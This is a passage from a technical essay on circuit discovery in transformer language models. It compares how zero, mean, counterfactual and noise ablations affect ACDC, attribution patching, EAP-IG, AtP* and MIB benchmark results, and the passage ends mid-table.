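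The threshold determines the size of the circuit ACDC returns. On the IOI task, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 found nine heads, all of them in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but no negative name movers. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 added both negative name movers, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that aren't in the published circuit. ACDC also has to run the model for each test. The nine-head search took eight minutes on one GPU, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours, which is why later methods estimate the effects from gradients.

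### The argument for resampling

Conmy and colleagues prefer counterfactual activations partly because much of the earlier circuit work had used them. They cite Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* for the argument in favor of these activations. Lawrence Chan and colleagues published *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about circuits, in 2022.

Redwood Research proposes that when researchers say a module doesn't matter for some behaviour, they mean that the model may rely on the general character of the module's outputs, such as their usual size, but not on anything in them that depends on the particular prompt. They can't mean that the model never uses the module's output, because replacing that output with enormous numbers would wreck the model. The most direct test is to replace the module's output with its output on a different prompt, drawn at random. The replacement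 has all the usual properties except a connection to the right answer.

Replacing a module's activations with zeros or averages instead tests whether a slightly different model without the module would still work. This takes the model off-distribution and can change its measured performance unpredictably. Suppose a model that estimates house prices answers slightly higher when an irrelevant module is set to its average, a value the module never takes on real prompts. Mean ablation will then improve the estimates for houses the model usually prices too low and worsen those for houses it prices too high, even though the module carries no relevant information.

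Zeros and averages also remove variation, which can make an important module look useless. Suppose that later components use a module's output when it looks like a real signal and otherwise use a substitute. A zero would trigger the substitute and preserve the behaviour, so the module would seem not to matter. A resampled output looks like a real signal, so later components would use it and the model would give a wrong answer, revealing that the module is important.

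Redwood Research also objects that Gaussian noise of a fixed size may have no effect on much larger activations. Matching the noise to the spread of the embeddings deals with this problem, at least at the input.

This seems a good argument against zeros, but it doesn't fully support what ACDC does. Redwood Research draws its replacements from the same prompts that show the behaviour, whereas ACDC draws them from prompts that don't. For IOI, ACDC's prompts contain three unrelated names with no repeats, so a duplicate-token head probably responds to them differently than to any IOI sentence. ACDC therefore removes the information that some name repeats, which a randomly chosen IOI sentence would have preserved. Circuit researchers usually want that information removed because it is part of the task, but that is a different justification from keeping the head's usual distribution.

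Resampling also doesn't prevent abnormal combinations of activations. ACDC reduces this problem by taking all the replacements for each clean prompt from one corrupted prompt, so the replacements are consistent with each other, though not with the clean activations around them.

### Scoring recovery against hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older pruning methods, which they adapted to find circuits. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can replace while keeping the circuit small and its output close to the full model's. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) scores each component using the gradient of the metric and keeps the components with the highest scores. Both methods originally replaced activations with zeros, so Conmy and colleagues extended them to use counterfactual activations.

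They scored all three methods on whether each edge a method kept belonged to the hand-found circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that a method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Changing the threshold changes how many edges the method keeps, and plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a method that keeps every correct edge before any wrong one.

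Random guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, but here it can give less. A method returns only a limited number of different circuits, and Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between them pessimistically, holding the true-positive rate constant from each circuit to the next. Suppose a method returns a single circuit with 60% of the correct edges and 10% of the wrong ones. Joining this point to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.75, while the pessimistic rule gives 0.54. An AUC far below 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the method ranks wrong edges above correct ones.

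A method can also have a high AUC and still include many wrong edges, because correct edges are rare. The greater-than circuit found by hand has 262 of the about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A false-positive rate of 1% would add more than 300 wrong edges, more than the whole circuit contains.

The hand-found circuits are approximate too. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to derive a list of edges. They connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the links between these heads and the MLPs. This produced 1,041 edges, and nobody had tested each one individually. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out some important ones.

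### Recovery with each kind of activation

With KL divergence as the metric, the edge-level AUCs were:

| Task | ACDC, counterfactual | ACDC, zeros | SP, counterfactual | SP, zeros | HISP, counterfactual | HISP, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.789 | 0.792 |

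ACDC did best on all three tasks with counterfactual activations. With zeros, its performance fell only a little on the docstring task but much more on IOI, where HISP overtook it. SP's performance fell more than ACDC's on every task, though only slightly more on IOI.

The losses from using zeros differ when the score counts nodes instead of edges. On greater-than, ACDC's node-level AUC was 0.890 with counterfactual activations and 0.887 with zeros, so ACDC identified the right components about as well with zeros, and the loss was mainly in identifying how they connect. On IOI, the node-level AUC fell from 0.880 with counterfactual activations to 0.458 with zeros, so ACDC was worse at identifying the components themselves.

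Changing the metric could lower ACDC's AUC as much as changing the replacement activations. When ACDC used each task's own metric with counterfactual activations, its edge-level AUC was 0.972 on docstring but only 0.461 on greater-than and 0.589 on IOI. Conmy and colleagues attribute the low scores to over-optimisation. A search for a high logit difference can remove parts of the model that reduce it, and on IOI such searches could reach logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. With the task's own metric, the greater-than AUC was slightly higher when ACDC used zeros instead of counterfactual activations, at 0.491.

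HISP's scores barely depend on the replacement, which is strange given how the method works. With counterfactual activations, the importance of a component C is the average over prompts of

|(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x)|

where F is the metric. With zeros, the term C(x′) disappears, leaving

|C(x) · ∂F/∂C(x)|

These formulas should often rank components differently. Head B in the constructed example writes 4 on both prompts, so the first formula gives it a score of 0. The second gives it 5 if we take the slope of D just below b = 4. Yet the published AUCs are identical to three decimal places on docstring and greater-than, and on all five tasks where HISP used the task's own metric.

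Conmy and colleagues don't explain this. It seems more likely that most of the figures for counterfactual activations and zeros came from the same importance scores than that the gradient vanished. The HISP columns are therefore poor evidence that a gradient-based method is insensitive to the replacement. The KL divergence from the full model does have zero slope when nothing has been ablated, because it is at its minimum there, so both formulas should return zero for every component. But a method that scored every component zero would hardly reach an AUC of 0.8, and the task metrics show the same agreement even though their slopes don't vanish in this way.

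### Lower loss with zeros

Conmy and colleagues also tested the methods on induction, without relying on a hand-found circuit. Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The model had two layers of attention heads, no MLPs, and 305 edges. The researchers counted the edges in each recovered subgraph and measured how much its output on held-out text differed from the full model's.

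Here all three methods generally found subgraphs with lower loss when they used zeros instead of counterfactual activations. Conmy and colleagues say it is unclear why a more destructive replacement should give better results. They suggest that zeros may especially disrupt negative components, which work against the task, so the rest of the circuit performs better.

A control experiment with "reset networks" makes this explanation less convincing. These networks have their weights shuffled inside each layer, so their activations are about the same size as the original's, but they should be unable to do the task. Methods still found subgraphs with lower loss when they used zeros, even though a shuffled network has no learned components that oppose the task. Some components might still oppose it by chance.

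Another possibility is that the two losses come from different tests. Researchers who search with zeros also evaluate the subgraph with every edge outside it set to zero, so those edges contribute nothing. An edge with an activation from another text, however, may push the model towards a word that fits that text. KL divergence heavily penalises an output that gives very little probability to a word the full model expects, so zeros can give a lower loss than misleading activations. This would apply to shuffled networks as well. Researchers could test this explanation by using counterfactual activations to evaluate the subgraphs found with zeros, and vice versa.

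The reset networks also suggest that low loss isn't always a good sign. With zeros, SP and HISP could find subgraphs of these shuffled networks that brought the output closer to the trained model's, and SP could do so to some extent with counterfactual activations. Conmy and colleagues take this as evidence that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. In their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) highlight this experiment and observe that ACDC didn't find such circuits.

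The advantage of zeros didn't extend to the docstring task. With logit difference as the metric and the same threshold of 0.067, ACDC returned these circuits:

| Replacement | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Zeros | 177 | 3.35 | −2.895 |

The full model has a mean logit difference of 0.48. The circuit found with zeros was nearly twice as large as the one found with counterfactual activations, and it still scored a wrong answer far above the correct one. Zeros gave lower loss on one task and much higher loss on another. The two tasks also used different models and metrics, so these results don't support a general rule about which replacement gives the better circuit.

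The choice between counterfactual activations and zeros may matter less when the threshold is high. On the induction task, ACDC with a threshold of 0.5623 found the same core heads with both replacements. These were induction heads 1.5 and 1.6, which continue the pattern, and previous-token head 0.0, which supplies them with information. Similarly, noise and swapped tokens identified the same strongest heads on some tasks.

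### Transformers compiled from a program

Nobody knows the complete algorithm behind GPT-2 small's behaviour, so the circuits used for scoring may be wrong. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), avoids this problem by turning a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers can work out from the program what each part of the network does.

Conmy and colleagues used two of these models. X-Proportion reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the answers are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. Reverse outputs a list in the opposite order. They measured the distance between the subgraph's output and the correct list instead of KL divergence, because these models don't output probabilities. The edge-level AUCs reversed the pattern from the language tasks:

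| Model | ACDC, counterfactual | ACDC, zeros | SP, counterfactual | SP, zeros | HISP, counterfactual | HISP, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

ACDC with zeros recovered both circuits perfectly at every positive threshold. Taken alone, this would suggest that the argument for resampling is wrong, since zeros worked better than resampling in the only models where the correct circuit seemed certain.

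These two models also change which option does better on average. Across all five tasks, with KL divergence for the language models, ACDC's mean AUC is 0.717 with counterfactual activations and 0.829 with zeros. On the language models alone, counterfactual activations do better.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. Atkinson and Prakash give ACDC an AUC of 0.596 across all tasks, below 0.692 for SP, and call its results relatively poor. Neither number follows from the published tables. In those tables, with counterfactual activations, ACDC leads SP by 0.717 to 0.657 when the language tasks use KL divergence, but SP leads by 0.636 to 0.580 when they use their own metrics.

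### The edge that carries only positions

Miller and colleagues explain the Tracr results by what one edge in X-Proportion does. The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head, along with the input and output. The MLP can mark which letters are "x", and the head can average these marks over the positions so far. To do so, the head needs information about which positions those are.

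The head gets this information directly from the input. The edge from the input to the head carries both the letters and their positions, but the program uses only the positions. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on what ablating the edge does to the positions.

Suppose that the clean sequence is y, x, z, x, w and the corrupted one is z, w, w, y, x. With resampling, the letters on this edge change, but the head doesn't use them. It uses the positions, which run from one to five in both sequences, so the output stays the same and ACDC deletes the edge at any positive threshold. With zeros, the positions disappear too, and ACDC keeps the edge. If the head then spread its attention evenly over all five letters, for example, it would output 0.4 at every position, which is right only at the last one.

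The edge is like head B in the constructed example, since the computation needs it but it carries nothing that differs between the prompts. Conmy and colleagues had included it in the correct circuit, so a method that used resampling could be marked wrong for deleting it, even though deleting it has no effect under resampling.

Miller and colleagues defined a second correct circuit, containing only the edges that the model needs under resampling. ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered this circuit perfectly on both Reverse and X-Proportion. The same reasoning should apply to Reverse. The model computes which position to copy from using the length of the list and the current position, but not the items in the list. If the clean and corrupted lists have the same length, resampling preserves that whole part of the computation.

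Besides changing the correct circuit, Miller and colleagues modified SP and HISP to test edges. The original versions chose nodes, and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two chosen nodes as part of the result. Such a method can't leave out an unimportant edge between two important nodes, so it might fail even against a suitable correct circuit. ACDC already tested edges, so its result is better evidence of how the correct circuit affects performance.

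Miller and colleagues show convincingly that the correct circuit depends on the ablation, but this may not fully explain why ACDC did so badly in the original experiment. Conmy and colleagues had noticed that resampling preserves positions, and they describe randomising the position information in the corrupted sequences to prevent this in the Tracr experiments. They report that without this change, ACDC recovered none of the components that depend only on position. If they used the change when they calculated the AUCs, the edge carried different positions in the corrupted run, and deleting the edge should have changed the output. Constant positions then couldn't be the reason for the scores of 0.679 and 0.200.

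### What the language-model scores compare

The same problem affects the AUCs for GPT-2 small and the docstring model, because researchers had also used particular ablations to find those circuits, none of which was zero ablation. They found the IOI and greater-than circuits using the prompts described earlier, with unrelated names and with 01 respectively, and the docstring circuit by patching activations between prompts with different argument names.

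All of these replacements tend to preserve what is constant across the prompts. For example, an edge in GPT-2 small that signals an upcoming name may carry the same information in an IOI sentence and its corrupted version, in which case the hand-found circuit would leave it out. If ACDC keeps this edge when using zeros, the AUC counts it as an error, although the model may need it to complete the sentence. The lower scores for zeros therefore partly reflect which ablation other researchers used to find the circuits by hand.

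Miller and colleagues conclude that overlap with a hand-found circuit can be misleading if that circuit was found using a different ablation, and that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit. They consider zero ablation suitable for a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation suitable for one who takes that behavior as given and wants to know how the model selects the right name.

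This view of the choice is useful, but it may overrate zeros. In X-Proportion, we can read the program and confirm that it uses the extra edge. In GPT-2 small, zeros may also add edges because later components behave abnormally when given a value they never normally receive. Zeros can also miss parts of the circuit that resampling finds, as happened with head A in the constructed example.

A mismatch with the hand-found circuits can't explain all the differences between methods either. On greater-than, ACDC and SP both used zeros and were scored against the same hand-found circuit, but their AUCs were 0.701 and 0.163, so something in SP itself must account for much of its fall.

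A researcher could take each edge that ACDC keeps only with zeros and replace its activation with the average over the clean prompts. If the average preserves the behaviour while zero breaks it, the edge supplies a constant that the model relies on. The researcher could then test what that constant does. If it makes the model more likely to predict a name, the edge belongs in the broader account of the task. If later components only subtract it again, the edge matters under zero ablation because of how the network happens to be parameterized.

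### Mean and zero ablation of attention heads

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, compared zeros with averages on the same three tasks. Their method splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the deviation from that average:

A(x) = μ + (A(x) − μ)

It then follows the deviation through the later layers, using rules that keep it separate from the average, and ranks the head by how much of the deviation reaches the output or other heads already in the circuit. The average acts as a replacement value, because only what differs from it counts as the head's contribution.

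The researchers added heads to a circuit in order of importance and ablated all the other heads. They measured faithfulness as

[m(circuit) − m(all heads ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all heads ablated)]

where m is the task's metric. On greater-than and docstring, the circuits tended to be more faithful with mean ablation than with zeros. On IOI, the two were about the same.

The IOI result contrasts with ACDC's, where zeros hurt performance more on IOI than on either of the other tasks. But the experiments measured different things. Hsu and colleagues left the MLPs intact and chose among heads, while Conmy and colleagues also ablated connections to and from MLPs. A circuit can reproduce the model's output well but overlap poorly with a hand-found circuit, for instance by using backup heads in place of name movers. So zeros may change which IOI components a search returns without making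 the circuit less faithful.

Hsu and colleagues say averages have an advantage because they preserve the general concept of the task. Their reference sets fit this explanation for two of the tasks, since they averaged over sentences with unrelated names for IOI and over prompts with random argument names for docstring. For greater-than, they used 100 prompts in which the end date had to fall in an earlier century than the start date, so no two-digit ending could be correct. These prompts are still about dates but change more than the start year, so they aren't equivalent to the 01 prompts.

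The faithfulness formula also complicates the comparison. Its baseline is the score with all heads ablated, which depends on whether the heads are replaced with zeros or averages, so the two curves use different scales. The published baselines also contain an error. For greater-than, the paper gives a baseline of −2.095, but this metric subtracts one total probability from another and can't fall below −1. The docstring task has exactly the same figure, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong table. If the researchers used it in the formula, it raised the faithfulness of their greater-than circuit. That circuit scores 0.761 and the full model 0.817, which gives a faithfulness of 0.98 with the published baseline and 0.93 with a baseline of zero.

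Hsu and colleagues also scored their method against hand-found circuits and got an average AUC of 0.97, but their lists of heads differ from those in other papers. Their greater-than circuit includes head 6.1, which is not among the seven heads listed earlier. By their list, the noise experiments with probability or KL divergence found six of eight correct heads instead of five of seven. Their docstring circuit includes heads 0.2 and 0.4, which Conmy and colleagues excluded as irrelevant on these prompts. Their IOI list has 11.0, apparently a typing error, where Wang and colleagues have the negative name mover 11.10. Two of these circuits have only eight heads, so a single disputed head can change the AUC noticeably, and small AUC differences between papers mean little even for the same circuit.

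## Attribution patching under different corruptions

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed for language models in 2022, estimates every edge's effect from one gradient calculation. The researcher still has to choose a replacement value, and that choice now also affects the estimate's accuracy, because a gradient describes only small changes and some replacements are far from the clean activation.

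### The linear estimate

Let m(x; A ← v) be the value of the metric on the clean prompt x when the researcher sets component A's output to v, and let m(x) be its value with nothing replaced. For a small change in A's output,

m(x; A ← v) − m(x) ≈ (v − A(x)) · ∂m/∂A

where ∂m/∂A is the gradient of the metric with respect to A's output in the clean run. The first factor, v − A(x), is the displacement from the clean activation to its replacement.

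With a counterfactual prompt x′, attribution patching needs a forward pass on x, a forward pass on x′, and a backward pass that computes the gradients for all components together. The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components, which matters most for fine-grained searches. In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, and ordinary activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each.

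Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component U to component V, V's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a small change in any of them affects the metric through the same gradient:

score(U → V) = [U(x′) − U(x)] · ∂m/∂(input of V)

All edges leaving U share a displacement, and all edges entering V share a gradient, so the same three passes are enough to score all of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. EAP averages the absolute scores over the prompts and keeps the k highest-scoring edges.

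Unlike ACDC, EAP scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, so it can miss components that back each other up. In Conmy and colleagues' toy model with two interchangeable heads, ACDC with zero ablation kept one of them. If we write that model's output as min(1, sum of the two heads), its gradient is zero around the clean sum of 2, so attribution patching gives both heads a score of zero.

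KL divergence, the usual metric for ACDC, doesn't work for attribution patching because its gradient is zero in the clean run. Suppose a model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.9. Lowering that token's logit by 1 raises the divergence to 0.059, but the linear estimate of the rise is 0. The estimate is 0 for any replacement, because it multiplies the displacement by the zero gradient. Syed and colleagues instead used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference.

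### The displacement under each corruption

When researchers insert corrupted values into a clean run, the corruption enters the estimate only through the displacement:

| Replacement | Displacement of A |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompt x′ | A(x′) − A(x) |
| Noise ε on the embeddings | A(x + ε) − A(x) |
| Average μ | μ − A(x) |
| Zero | −A(x) |

The gradient is the same in every row, so one backward pass is enough to compare all four. If the researcher instead restores clean activations in a corrupted run, the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Noise then affects both the activation difference and the gradient, which is computed in a model that may already be in an abnormal state.

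A large displacement can still produce a low score. If head B in the constructed example wrote 5 instead of 4, slightly more than is needed to pass head A's signal at full strength, the gradient with respect to B would be zero. Attribution patching would therefore give B a score of zero under every replacement, even though setting B to zero would lower the output from 5 to 0.

The linear estimate also removes a distinction between averages and resampled activations. Averaging the signed scores over many random replacements A(z) gives

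mean of [(A(z) − A(x)) · ∂m/∂A] = (μ − A(x)) · ∂m/∂A

which is exactly the score for mean ablation. Activation patching can give different answers in these two cases because the model isn't linear. Taking absolute values before averaging, as both Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues do, keeps the scores apart, since positive and negative effects no longer cancel.

Adding noise ε at the embedding gives an attribution score of ε · g, where g is the gradient there. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the signed score averages to zero over many draws. At the usual noise level of three standard deviations (3σ), the absolute score averages about 2.4σ‖g‖, which depends on the gradient's length but not its direction. Swapping the token's embedding e for e′ gives (e′ − e) · g, which depends on how well the gradient aligns with the difference between the two embeddings. Noise therefore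 measures how sensitive the metric is to changes in a token generally, while a swap measures its sensitivity to one particular change. This contrast is less clear deeper in the model, because nonlinear layers have already transformed the noise.

### When the replacement is far away

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) illustrates how the approximation fails. At a clean input of 4, the output is 0.982 and the curve is nearly flat (slope 0.0177). The last column uses gradients at five evenly spaced points between the clean input and the replacement, a remedy discussed below.

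| Replacement | True change | Linear estimate | Estimate from five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.101 | −0.035 | −0.101 |
| −4 | −0.964 | −0.141 | −0.968 |

The estimate is too small by a factor of 2.9 for the nearer replacement and 6.8 for the farther one. A component whose replacement crosses the steep part of the curve can look only moderately important even though it controls the output.

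A distant replacement can also cause an overestimate, because the linear estimate keeps growing after the sigmoid has levelled off. A replacement of −60 gives an estimate of −1.13, a larger fall than the sigmoid can produce. Starting on the steep part of the sigmoid also leads to overestimates. Moving from a clean input of 0 to −4 changes the output by −0.48, but the estimate is −1.

Syed and colleagues found overestimates of this second kind in the small docstring model. Each edge's attribution score correlated fairly weakly with its effect measured by activation patching (R² = 0.27). For the edges with the most extreme scores, they moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the effect.

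They also report a line of best fit with a slope of 0.531 and conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but this doesn't follow from the slope. In ordinary linear regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the two sets of scores must have about the same standard deviation. The slope is low mainly because the scores agree poorly, and it would be low even if attribution patching estimated the typical effect size correctly.

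Corruption by noise should make the approximation worse than a swap does, at least near the input. The first term that the linear estimate ignores is

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the displacement and H is the matrix of second derivatives. It grows with the square of the distance. By the rough calculation given earlier, noise moves an embedding about 2.1 times as far as a swap between unrelated tokens, so with similar curvature in all directions the ignored term would be 4.5 times as large. Most of the noise also points in directions at right angles to the gradient. That part adds nothing to the linear estimate but can still add to the error. None of the comparisons discussed here measures this error separately for noise and swapped tokens, so how much it matters in practice is unknown.

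### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average taken at several points between the clean and corrupted states. If only one component moves, the result approaches the true effect as the number of points grows. Five points were enough in the sigmoid example. Michael Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP in 2024 to make EAP-IG. Its cheaper version moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other:

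score(U → V) = [U(x′) − U(x)] · average over t of ∂m/∂(input of V), computed at x + t(x′ − x)

A second version interpolates the activations inside the model. It is slower, because the number of passes also grows with the number of layers.

The estimate depends on the points at which the gradients are computed. Another variant, *clean-corrupted*, averages the gradients at the two ends only. In the sigmoid example with a replacement of −4, the sigmoid is equally flat at both ends, so this variant gives the same poor estimate as before, −0.141. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that EAP-IG with one step computes its gradient at the counterfactual input because of how the method spaces its points. For the replacement of 2, that would give −0.210, about twice the true change.

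The inputs along the path depend on the corruption. With a counterfactual prompt, both ends of the path are ordinary text, but the points between them aren't. Halfway from "John" to "Mary", the model receives a mixture of two embeddings that corresponds to no token. With noise, only the clean end is ordinary text, and the noise level increases along the path. An average or zero activation doesn't come from any prompt, so it doesn't define a path through the inputs. A researcher can instead interpolate between activations, which for zeros means gradually scaling the component's output down to zero.

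Moving the whole input also changes what the score measures. In the first noise draw of the constructed example, (a, b) moved from (2, 4) to (1, 1) and the output D fell from 5 to 1:

| Method | Size of A's effect | Size of B's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the noised value into the clean run | 1 | 3.75 |
| Restore the clean value in the noised run | 0.25 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients along the input path | 0.625 | 3.375 |

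Here integrated gradients gives each head the midpoint between its scores from the two directions of patching. The two midpoints add up to the full fall of 4, but neither equals the effect of patching that head alone. With the counterfactual prompt, only A changes, and all three methods give 4 for A and 0 for B. So averaging gradients can correct a misleading slope, but it can't reveal a component that the counterfactual prompt leaves unchanged.

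### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues address a more specific problem, which is that the gradient understates the importance of a head's queries and keys when the head gives one token nearly all its attention. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token it can attend to, and the softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into attention weights. When only one key varies, its weight is a sigmoid of its dot product with the query. The sigmoid is almost flat when the weight is near 1, so the gradient is close to zero even if the query and key matter to the output.

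Their improved method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax with the replacement query or key and uses a gradient only for what follows:

estimate = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · ∂m/∂(attention weights)

If the metric depends linearly on the attention weight, the correction recovers the whole −0.964 in the sigmoid example. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes. On a prompt pair about cities in Pythia-12B, the correction removed many cases where attribution patching had ranked important queries and keys too low.

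The second change in AtP*, GradDrop, deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the results. This takes one backward pass per layer.

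Kramár and colleagues examined three components whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated until GradDrop corrected the estimates. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits their explanation that direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

Their set-up covers only replacements from another prompt, not zeros or averages, though they say the method could be reformulated. The attention correction seems easy to extend. Setting a query to zero makes all its dot products equal, so on a 15-token prompt an attention weight of 0.98 would fall to 0.07. An ordinary gradient would miss most of that fall, but recalculating the softmax would capture it. The same applies to noise, which nearly abolished head 0.10's usual attention in the IOI experiments.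 However, these attention patterns are abnormal, and measuring their effects accurately doesn't make them more relevant to how the model normally works.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter, then testing the top-ranked components with activation patching. This takes some extra runs but removes components wrongly ranked high. It can't recover components ranked too low to be tested, so AtP* concentrates on those.

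### Counterfactual, mean and optimal values on MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares several replacements while keeping the attribution method fixed, running EAP with counterfactual activations, with averages, and in a few cases with the learned constants of optimal ablation. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder part.

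For each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and calculated the faithfulness f of each. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

where k is the share of edges in the circuit. Lower is better, and random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

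| Task | Model | EAP, counterfactual | EAP, mean | EAP, optimal | EAP-IG on inputs, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.25 | – | 0.04 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.04 | – | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.07 | – | 0.00 |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
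| MCQA | Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.20 | – | 0.06 |
| MCQA | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.16 | – | 0.14 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.22 | – | 0.04 |
| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | – | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.20 | – | 0.22 |

Counterfactual activations scored better than averages in all 11 rows, with a mean CMD of 0.075 against 0.191. Switching from EAP to EAP-IG lowered the mean further, but only to 0.068. That gain came entirely from IOI in Qwen-2.5, and plain EAP was slightly better over the other ten rows.

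This test of the replacements isn't neutral, because every circuit was scored using counterfactual ablation. Circuits found with averages were therefore scored under conditions they hadn't been selected for. Mueller and colleagues point this out, and they expected counterfactual activations to perform best for that reason. Measuring how much the mismatch contributes would require scoring all the circuits again with mean and optimal ablation.

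One part of the benchmark avoids the mismatch. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit, following the earlier InterpBench project, and used AUROC (higher is better) to measure how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest. EAP scored 0.73 with counterfactual activations, 0.78 with averages and 0.77 with optimal values, which reverses the order in most of the table. The differences are small and come from a single artificial model, so they don't show that averages are better, but they make the counterfactual advantage elsewhere look less general.

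CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, since those with up to a tenth of the edges cover only a tenth of the range of k. The IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues reconstructed has about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges. If a method's circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 3%, its CMD would rise by only about 0.03. The gap of 0.26 between averages and counterfactual activations on GPT-2 small must therefore come mostly from much larger circuits.

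Better estimates of single edges don't guarantee better circuits either. Exact activation patching of each edge scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, worse than EAP's 0.15. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that both methods test edges one at a time, while removing many edges together can have a different effect. Syed and colleagues similarly found that EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though EAP agreed only weakly with activation patching.

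Later work on the benchmark has continued to vary the gradient calculation more than the replacement activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* swaps the gradient calculation in two of the benchmark's best methods for another attribution rule, RelP, and uses counterfactual ablation throughout.

### Variation between prompts and datasets

A circuit also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measure how much it changes when the sample or the method changes. They study the IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

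They first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI and greater-than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's scores were also generally smaller than the exact effects, whereas in the docstring model they were overestimates. So some of the variation comes from the model, which uses an edge more on some prompts than on others, and the gradient approximation adds more.

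To compare whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They used EAP-IG to find circuits on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average index over pairs of circuits.

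| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
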